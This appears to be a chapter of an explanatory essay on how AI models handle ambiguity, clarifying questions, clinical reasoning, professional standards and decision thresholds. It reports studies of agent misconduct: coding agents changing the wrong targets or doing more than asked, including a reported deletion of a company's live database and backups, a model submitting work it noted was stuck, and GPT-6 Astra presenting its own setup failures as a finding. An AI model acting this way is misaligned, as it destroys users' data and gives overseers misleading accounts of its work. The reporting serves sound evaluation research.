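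In an American insurance dispute, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" in the ordinary meaning of the word. ChatGPT's answer was an unqualified yes, with an explanation, but differently worded prompts produced the opposite answer. Answers also vary when models apply general principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several models judged the same scenarios by a written rule about benefit to humanity and disagreed on 85% of them.

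Supporters of the practice argue that a model can approximate how most people read a word, and that it is more consistent than a judge who picks a convenient dictionary. If "landscaping" has one ordinary meaning, the reversals are errors, and a better model would make fewer of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead think the word has several defensible meanings, and that a judge should weigh them and give reasons a higher court can review. On that view, a perfectly stable model could be worse, because nobody would suspect another reading existed. They seem right about hard cases, which are the ones that reach a judge. But their paper offers arguments and examples, and doesn't measure how often collapse does harm.

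The reversals can help detect ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and the case goes to a person if the verdicts differ. This catches ambiguity only when the model interprets the paraphrases differently.

### Agents that guess

An agent that misinterprets a request may delete the wrong thing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 69 routine tasks in running software, such as removing old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) or restarting a service. Each task had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The agents could act without confirmation. "Overstepped" in the table means that the agent changed the wrong thing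 or did more than the task required. Each agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

| Harness and model | Asked | Overstepped | Did the task safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% | 36.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
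| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% |

These figures are based on all runs. The abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, which is higher because it is based only on runs in which the agent acted.

Vagueness about the target reduced safety the most. The share of the agents' actions that were safe fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it used a phrase, such as "the old one", that fitted several objects. Guessing among several candidates will usually fail, so the mistake was to act at all. The agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but the stakes had almost no effect on whether they acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or live system. Most of the models were small, and stronger ones may be more careful.

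Ji and colleagues think that the tendency to ask clarifying questions comes mainly from the model, and that the harness then encourages or suppresses it. But *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. More questions don't guarantee fewer mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its maker's harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped just as often and completed fewer tasks safely.

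### Too many questions

An agent that asks about everything is of little use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. People who approve nearly every request may stop reading them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew.

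Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, designed a score that addresses this objection. They put three to five obstacles into each of 300 programming and database tasks, for example by asking for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real obstacle. Recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a real obstacle. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. An agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five obstacles would have 80% recall but 8% precision, and would score 14.5%.

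No model did well at both finding obstacles and asking relevant questions. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about 22.7% of the obstacles and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61.2%, and only 54.3% of each model's questions were relevant. Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. The drop is this large partly because a task fails if a single obstacle remains. A model that finds each of four obstacles 61% of the time finds all four only 14% of the time. The share of obstacles a model asks about is therefore a fairer measure than the share of tasks it solves, though Opus 4.6's 61% is still poor.

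Nearly half of these questions were wasted, and many obstacles went unmentioned, so the models could have asked better questions without asking more. Models sometimes failed even after noticing a problem. In 45% of one class of its failures, Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Training helps with some of this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, which improved its precision and recall. After training only on database tasks, the model also asked better questions on programming tasks.

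When an agent can ask questions also matters. Without access to the database, Opus 4.6 identified only 11% of the obstacles, because most became apparent only after work had begun. Requiring an agent to ask all its questions at the start would avoid interruptions, but the agent would miss most of what it needs to ask.

Whether an agent should interrupt someone with a question depends on what it would otherwise do. Sometimes it can look up the missing fact, or state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts stating an assumption separately from both asking and failing to notice the gap. A stated assumption works well in a research report, where the reader can correct it and ask for another version, but it offers no protection when the action is irreversible. In a 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues describe, an agent working on a task meant for a test environment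 reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups.

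## Revising an expert opinion as evidence arrives

Suppose the analyst asks who owns the storage account behind the 3 a.m. backup and learns that it belongs to a contractor the company hired last month. Theft is now less likely, though an intruder could have stolen the contractor's password. The analyst has to judge how much less likely, without a published figure to rely on. The best evidence on whether language models can make this kind of judgement comes from medicine, where educators have long wanted to test the skill separately from medical knowledge.

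Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change in belief when a new finding arrives, makes the difference between knowing a fact and weighing it clear:

odds after = odds before × (how often the finding occurs with the disease ÷ how often it occurs without it)

If a doctor gives a disease a 30% chance, the odds are 3 to 7. A finding that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in similar patients without it raises the odds to 9 to 7, or about 56%. A finding that is equally common in both groups leaves the odds unchanged, even if every textbook lists it as a symptom. A student who has memorised the list may know how common a symptom is in patients with the disease but not in those without it. To that student, a cough seems to confirm pneumonia even when most patients without pneumonia are coughing too.

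### The script concordance test

The script concordance test measures this change in belief directly. A question begins with a short case and a hypothesis, such as a woman who is suddenly short of breath and may have a blood clot in her lungs. It then adds one fact, perhaps that she had a knee replaced two weeks ago. The test-taker rates how this fact changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

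Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend the format for ambiguous or uncertain situations. Experts may disagree about these, so there is no answer key. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and each rating earns

credit = panel members who chose it ÷ panel members who chose the most popular rating

If 10 of 15 experts choose +1 and the other 5 choose 0, the credits are:

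| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The panel members would average (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 15 = 0.83 on this question, so experts normally score well below 100%. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave such a test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. The researchers had first dropped 20 of their 90 questions, which may have widened the gaps between groups, but scores that rise with experience are a good sign. In other formats, scores often don't rise this way. Experienced clinicians sometimes did worse on written simulations of patient care than doctors just finishing their training, according to *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*.

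McCoy and colleagues gave the test to language models in a 2025 NEJM AI study. PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that they used 750 questions from ten datasets covering several specialties. The models often did worse than senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. Unlike the experts, the models chose +2 and −2 too often and seldom chose 0. ICT&health's *Study* adds that they overrated trivial details, and that some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful had made the overconfidence worse.

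The scoring exaggerates one part of this problem. In the example above, a model that answers +2 gets the direction right but scores nothing, while someone who knows no medicine and always answers 0 gets half a mark. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from a habit of giving strong ratings, which ought to be fairly easy to correct. Overrating a trivial detail is a worse fault, because the model is treating a finding as evidence when it is about as common without the disease as with it. The panel may also be wrong, and if ten of the fifteen experts overrate a finding, a model that weighs it correctly loses marks.

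Training a model to reason at length before it answers didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained this way, does better than the older GPT-4o on other medical tests but scored below it in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the study. In the published version, OpenAI's later o3, which also reasons at length, did better than both.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

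On script concordance questions, the models revised their opinions too much in response to weak evidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abandon the obvious answer at all when a single fact rules it out. Its test, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing a better one.

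In one question, a lethargic patient is taking blood thinners, a combination that in an exam usually points to bleeding in the brain. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still considered one possible because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal, although a patient without a brain could not have a normal recording. In another question, about taking the blood pressure of a patient with an amputated limb, o1 proposed a special forehead cuff, which does not exist. Other questions give a laboratory value just past the usual cut-off for treatment and then describe a patient to whom that cut-off doesn't apply. Of the 100 questions, 53 include the option to seek more information.

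On Kim and colleagues' test questions, five doctors averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores, because the test included only questions that at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question 15 times.

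The doctors were also susceptible to the effect. There were 20 questions that most of them got wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered 9 of those correctly. Five doctors are also a small sample. A more serious weakness is that, as in BrainBench, every question contains a twist, so it helps to suspect a trick every time. Kim and colleagues compared the results with ordinary exam questions, on which the models did far better, but those questions differ from the mARC-QA ones in many ways besides the twist.

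Bedi and colleagues made a smaller change in a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open. They took 100 questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A clinician confirmed that this was now the only right choice in 68 of the questions. Picking the option that best fits the usual pattern would then give a wrong answer, whereas someone who has worked out the diagnosis should notice that it is missing from the list.

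PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models in the study, all of which date from 2024 or early 2025. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26, though these may be only the errors that the swap added. The spread matters more than the exact counts because it means that not all language models share the weakness. The new task is also harder in itself, and doctors would probably lose marks on it too, because choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option with some confidence, whereas a normal exam question requires only finding the best one.

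*MedEinst* (2026) is the closest thing to a rerun on newer models. It compares models' diagnoses of ordinary cases and of altered versions of those cases. It found that leading models were accurate on the ordinary cases but "severely susceptible to statistical shortcuts". It provides little evidence about rare diseases or patients with several complicated illnesses at once.

In April 2026, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 standard cases that unfold in stages. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. When given all the information, they named the right disease more than 90% of the time, as Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports. They were much weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain what is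 known so far. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) reports that they settled on a single answer too early. Models in ClinDet-Bench made a similar mistake when they filled in missing test results. Models built for reasoning did better than earlier ones, but the medical reference service epocrates calls the improvement incremental.

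### Asking questions and ordering tests

The strongest result in the models' favour comes from a test in which they had to collect the evidence themselves. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests, and then commits to one diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If a test result isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because in early trials the reply "not available" revealed which tests were irrelevant to the case. A third model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

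Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between those diseases, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the others' work. The procedure therefore requires the model to revise its opinion as evidence arrives, which is the skill that script concordance tests measure.

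Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the final results, which *Science* published in October 2026. MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

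One patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums, and teeth that loosened and fell out. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that GPT-5 on its own focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests, and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

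The 2025 version of the study gives a better idea of where the accuracy comes from:

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those than on the full set. Most of the cases in that subset appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain the scores.

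Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 points, while the panel of five roles added about three to o3, too few to rule out chance. But the panel did reduce the amount of evidence o3 needed. Working alone, o3 spent more than twice as much on tests as the physicians did. Nori and colleagues read some of these cases and found that o3 seemed to hold on to its first impression and order tests that were reasonable but didn't narrow the possibilities much. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other things, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser early on, the patient admitted drinking it, and the whole case cost $795. So o3 could weigh evidence economically, but it did so much more consistently when the procedure required it.

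### What the doctors could use, and what the cases leave out

The 21 physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and could not use a search engine, because the published answers are online. The Science paper's figure of 36% is fairer because its physicians could use references, but it still compares the system with individual physicians, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison. The 47-point gap is therefore better evidence of what a generalist might gain from the system than of whether the system beats a good hospital.

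The emergency cases partly address this, because generalists see more patients like these. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a set of cases from hospital records that read more like discharge summaries. As expected, the physicians did better on the emergency cases than on the difficult ones, but the system still led by 33 points.

A larger omission is that none of the 304 patients in the difficult set is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A doctor who suspected a rare disease in every tired patient would do a lot of harm in an ordinary clinic, but might score quite well on this set.

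The simulation also counts the dollar cost of tests but not their pain, risk or waiting time, and the gatekeeper answers in clinical language, whereas a real patient might forget or mislead. The results it invents may also be tidier than real ones, because it has access to the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussion, agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis. It is unknown whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

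### Why the results disagree

Differences in model age explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models that did badly on mARC-QA date from 2024, and the jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much one or two generations can add. But age can't explain why the same model does well at one task and badly at another, as OpenAI's o1 series does. The series did clearly worse than the five doctors on mARC-QA, yet Brodeur and colleagues reported in Science in April 2026 that it outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. On 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to epocrates, its list of possible diseases included the right one 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview, which did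 worse than GPT-4o on script concordance.

The format of the cases also matters. The questions in mARC-QA list a tempting wrong answer among the options, while a simulated consultation has no list of options. A consultation also gives a model chances to recover from overrating an early clue, because the next result may contradict it, and the mistake usually adds only the price of another test. In a script concordance question, the model receives one new fact and then gives its judgement, so no later evidence can correct a mistake.

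The skill being tested probably explains most of the remaining difference. Recognising scurvy depends on knowing about a disease that few doctors ever see and connecting it with the patient's diet, after which a blood test settles the diagnosis. Language models have broader and more detailed knowledge of diseases than any generalist, so this kind of case suits them. Script concordance tests measure judgement about how far to shift a belief when nothing settles the diagnosis, and broad knowledge helps less with that. The Mass General Brigham study offers the cleanest comparison, because it used the same models and patients for different tasks. The models were good at naming the disease once they had all the information, but poor at keeping the right possibilities open before that. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since a list of diseases can be wrong in more ways than a single diagnosis.

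If this explanation is right, a model should handle the 3 a.m. backup well when the company's records can settle the matter and the model searches them. It would be less reliable when it learns only that the account belongs to a new contractor.

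## Unwritten standards in professional work

A blood test can confirm scurvy, so it is easy to check whether the diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right about that patient. No similar test exists for a tax adviser's letter or a plan for an experiment. Several versions could be good, and the worst fault may be an omission that few readers would spot. The adviser may answer the client's question correctly but overlook a bigger problem that the client didn't know to mention. An accurate report may be useless to an employer if it doesn't meet standards that nobody has written down because everyone who works there already knows them. When an experiment gives an odd result, an experienced researcher suspects the setup before announcing a discovery, without being told to.

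Faults like these matter more as plain mistakes become rarer. Mollick (2026), who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Several tests from the second half of 2026 are meant to catch these gaps with a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one.

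### Problems that nobody raised

In one case in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if she lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale. OpenAI's Astra correctly told her that both dates qualify.

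But if the sale falls through and Anna has to find another buyer, she may miss the deadline. For a sale at the end of August 2027, the five years start in late August 2022, and she lived in the condo for only the first two of them. If she sells any later, she no longer qualifies. At a tax rate of 15%, losing the whole exclusion would cost her $37,500. None of Astra's five answers mentioned this deadline, while all five of Claude Opus 5.5's did, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

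The tax benchmark has 50 environments, each an assignment with its own files, and 1,789 files in total. In one of them, a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows its crews working in five states, which may affect where it owes tax. The evidence is in the folder, but nothing the client says would lead an agent to look for it. Opus 5.5 doesn't always check for such evidence. It told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, without verifying this, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim.

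An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria that tax experts wrote for the assignment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If every assignment had five attempts, as Anna's did, these are 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and the differences are too small to rank the three models reliably. The strict threshold makes the work look worse than it is, because an attempt can fail and still be useful. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of 40 independent criteria would pass only about 22% of the time. The threshold makes some sense for tax returns, where a single omission can be expensive.

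Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to companies that build models, so it benefits from a test that suggests models need more of both. That is a reason for caution about the pass rates, which depend on what Surge AI's experts chose to require, but not about Anna's deadline, which anyone can check with a calendar.

The data can also contain a problem that nobody has raised. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk from past records. In one setting, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody steps in. Because nobody can observe harm directly, the records show whether someone reported the child again within six months. But workers had stepped in for some of these children, and the help that followed may have prevented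 a second report.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 children, with these invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Children whom workers investigated | 80 | 0 |
| Second reports without an investigation | 40% | 20% |
| Second reports after an investigation | 10% | – |
| Second reports in the records | 16% | 20% |

The earlier investigations lowered group A's recorded rate to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. A program trained on all the records would therefore rank group A as safer than group B, although group A's children are at twice the risk if nobody investigates.

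In symbols, X stands for what the records say about a child, Y for the recorded outcome, and T for whether workers investigated (1) or not (0). Y(0) is the outcome that would have followed without an investigation. The hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], the average of that outcome for children with the same record, but a program trained on everyone estimates E[Y | X]. The simplest remedy is to train it only on children whom nobody investigated, because under certain assumptions

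E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

For group A this gives the correct 40%. One assumption is that, among children with the same record, the workers' choice had nothing to do with the child's risk. If the workers also reacted to a caller's frightened voice, which nobody recorded, the children they left alone were safer than others with the same record, and the estimate will still be too low.

Zhang and Coston used the same trap in two other settings, one about healthcare costs and the other about earnings and job training. The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the right quantity. "Setting described" means the prompt explained in ordinary language how the decision affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but didn't state what to estimate.

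| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six older models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six older models, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models clearly have the relevant knowledge, since they use the remedy when given a plain description of the situation. Without that description, they mostly fail to use it. They may have done better on job training because those data are well known in research on this problem. Results also varied widely between models. On child welfare without a hint, Opus 5.5 was right in 24 of 30 responses, Fable 5.1 in 7, and the other three models in 3 combined.

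In fairness, models given the prompt without a hint followed its instruction to predict second reports. In 57% of their responses on child welfare, the newer models identified the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code. Most of those responses (63 of 86) warned that the predictions did not show the risk without an investigation. This is a much smaller failing than not noticing the problem, because a careful supervisor could read the warning and ask for a better program, but supervisors may not be that careful. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly assigned an AI agent a preferred outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts working with it chose that measure.

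### Doubting an odd result

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho tried out AI agents on three tasks that people there had done, and the agents failed all three. He argued that subjective grading of realistic work is an underrated way to track AI's effect on jobs. In a larger test in October 2026, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

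In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), one of GPT-6 Astra's tasks was to run a pilot experiment, a small trial to find out whether a larger study would work. The paper reports that Astra set too low a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models in its experiment could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

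A researcher would want to know where the failed runs stopped. If they all stopped at the limit, the limit caused the failures, and the remedy is to raise it and run them again. Otherwise, blank answers look the same as wrong ones in the final score. If the models would have been right 80% of the time and the blanks were spread evenly, counting each blank as a failure would lower the score to about 62%. Nothing in the data would look broken, and someone who read only the report would underestimate the models.

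The best of the six models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch's threshold for handing over a task is 100%. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would reject or revise every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Mantell and Stewart report the same pattern across the tasks, with the leading models doing best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

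Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

### House style and local custom

Some of Epoch's requirements concern house style. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The model produced a graph too crowded with information to communicate well, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment. The examples may not have helped much because they show what a good chart contains, so the model had to infer what the designers had left out.

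Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work and has dropped the task from its test. This makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do. But if Epoch drops each task that a model masters, the average score will cover only unsolved tasks and may stay well below 100% even while AI takes over more of the work.

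Selection plays a larger part in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), which tests advice to executives. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on in European companies. The answers depend on customs and rules that vary by country, such as the role of the works council, which represents employees, in a German staffing decision. For each question, they also listed 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. They then had to rewrite the question or the list until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60% of the points. This took about 30 attempts on average, so the final questions favour points that models tend to leave out.

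Two experts in the field graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They marked every checklist point as met, partly met or missed, scored the answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities such as reasoning and clarity, and ranked all the answers to each question. Grading the six models' answers to one question took about five hours. An answer counted as solving the question if it covered at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 for quality.

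| | Questions solved | Checklist covered | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts (33 questions only) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 |

The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. Only 33 of the 413 questions have an expert's ideal answer, and the people who wrote those answers also wrote the questions and the checklists, so they knew which points the graders would look for. They lead Fable 5 by 33 percentage points on the checklist, but by only 0.19 on a five-point scale of general quality. Still, graders put the expert's answer first 74% of the time, compared with one time in seven by chance. The experts' answers were probably better, though by less than the gap between 92.4% and 56.9% suggests. A fairer comparison would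 use answers from other experts who had never seen the checklist.

The models scored worst on reasoning, which covered whether the logic was sound and whether the recommendation respected the constraints in the question. They scored relatively well on following local rules and institutions, so local custom doesn't seem to have been their main difficulty.

### Do graders reward their own habits?

An expert may mark an answer down just because they would have written it differently. Grading without names doesn't prevent this, and there is good evidence that taste matters. When two EuroExec graders ranked the same answers, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, they agreed on which of two answers was better about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The podcast Justified Posteriors reports a similar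 figure, 70% agreement between experts, for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. One expert's preference between two decent answers is therefore weak evidence that the preferred answer is better.

Individual graders' quirks mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions. Arnal and colleagues recalculated the results using only the ten harshest graders and then only the ten most lenient, and the models ranked in nearly the same order both times. The only exception was that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored too closely to separate when the harshest graders were used. But habits shared by a whole profession don't cancel out. If European managers generally like a plan with dates and named tools, all 47 graders may reward one, even where a looser plan would work better. Comparing managers with one another can't reveal this, and EuroExec has no evidence of how the advice turned out, which would be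 needed to detect it.

Using a model as the grader doesn't remove the difficulty. Arnal and colleagues tried DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. But it exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 a quality score of 4.54 instead of the experts' 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 instead of 3.04. It may well also have biases of its own.

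For an employer, shared habits are sometimes the right standard. Epoch has to publish its charts under its own name, so a cluttered chart fails there even if another organisation might accept it. Such a failure is weaker evidence of whether the model could work elsewhere. The objection is weak for faults that someone outside the profession can verify, such as the missing tax deadline or the blank runs in the pilot experiment. Some failures in GDPval also had nothing to do with taste. Justified Posteriors reports that 2.7% of the tasks the AI lost involved a "catastrophic error", such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

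## Turning a belief into an action

Employers seldom write down how much worse one mistake is than another, but anyone acting on an uncertain alert needs at least a rough idea. Two analysts who both think the 3 a.m. backup has a 5% chance of being theft may reasonably disagree about disconnecting the file server if a shutdown would harm one analyst's company more than the other's.

Decision theory reduces the problem to a short calculation. Let p be the probability of theft, c_FN the cost of a miss (leaving the server connected during a theft) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (disconnecting it over a harmless backup). If a correct choice costs nothing, the average costs are

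- disconnecting: (1 − p) × c_FP
- waiting: p × c_FN

Disconnecting is at least as good as waiting when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Rearranged, this means the analyst should act when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, and it depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1/11, or about 0.091, if a miss is ten times as bad.

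Suppose a missed theft does 100 units of harm and a needless shutdown does 10. At p = 0.05, waiting does 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average and disconnecting does 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the server should stay connected. The analyst can decide without exact figures, because at this probability disconnecting is better only if a missed theft is more than 19 times as bad as a needless shutdown (0.95 ÷ 0.05). People can often judge whether it is, even when they can't put a number on either mistake.

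Doctors know the same rule from the work of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This version is a reminder that c_FN, the penalty for a miss, should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If half the files have already left the building, c_FN falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises to 10/60, or 0.167.

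The rule can also mislead people who count the same event twice. A patient who has had a blood clot may get another, and doctors diagnose a recurrence only when the new clot appears. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the new clot should not then be used as both the disease and the harm. They instead treat the patient's predisposition as certain, and compare the risk of another clot with the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. An analyst could make the same mistake with a leaked password by including the chance that someone uses it in both the probability and the harm.

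### What a phone call is worth

The analyst could also phone the administrator. If the answer settles the matter before any more files leave, the analyst will make the right choice either way, and the average cost falls from 5 to 0. The call is therefore worth up to 5. In general,

value of an answer that settles the matter = the smaller of p × c_FN and (1 − p) × c_FP

This value is highest at the action threshold, where it reaches 9.1 in the example, and falls to zero as the analyst becomes certain. It is also zero for any question whose answer wouldn't change the action.

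If waking the administrator counts as a loss of 1, the analyst should call when the probability of theft is between 1% and 90%. The analyst should dismiss the alert below that range and disconnect the server without asking above it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical equivalent, in which a doctor should order a test before deciding whether to treat if the probability of disease is between two thresholds.

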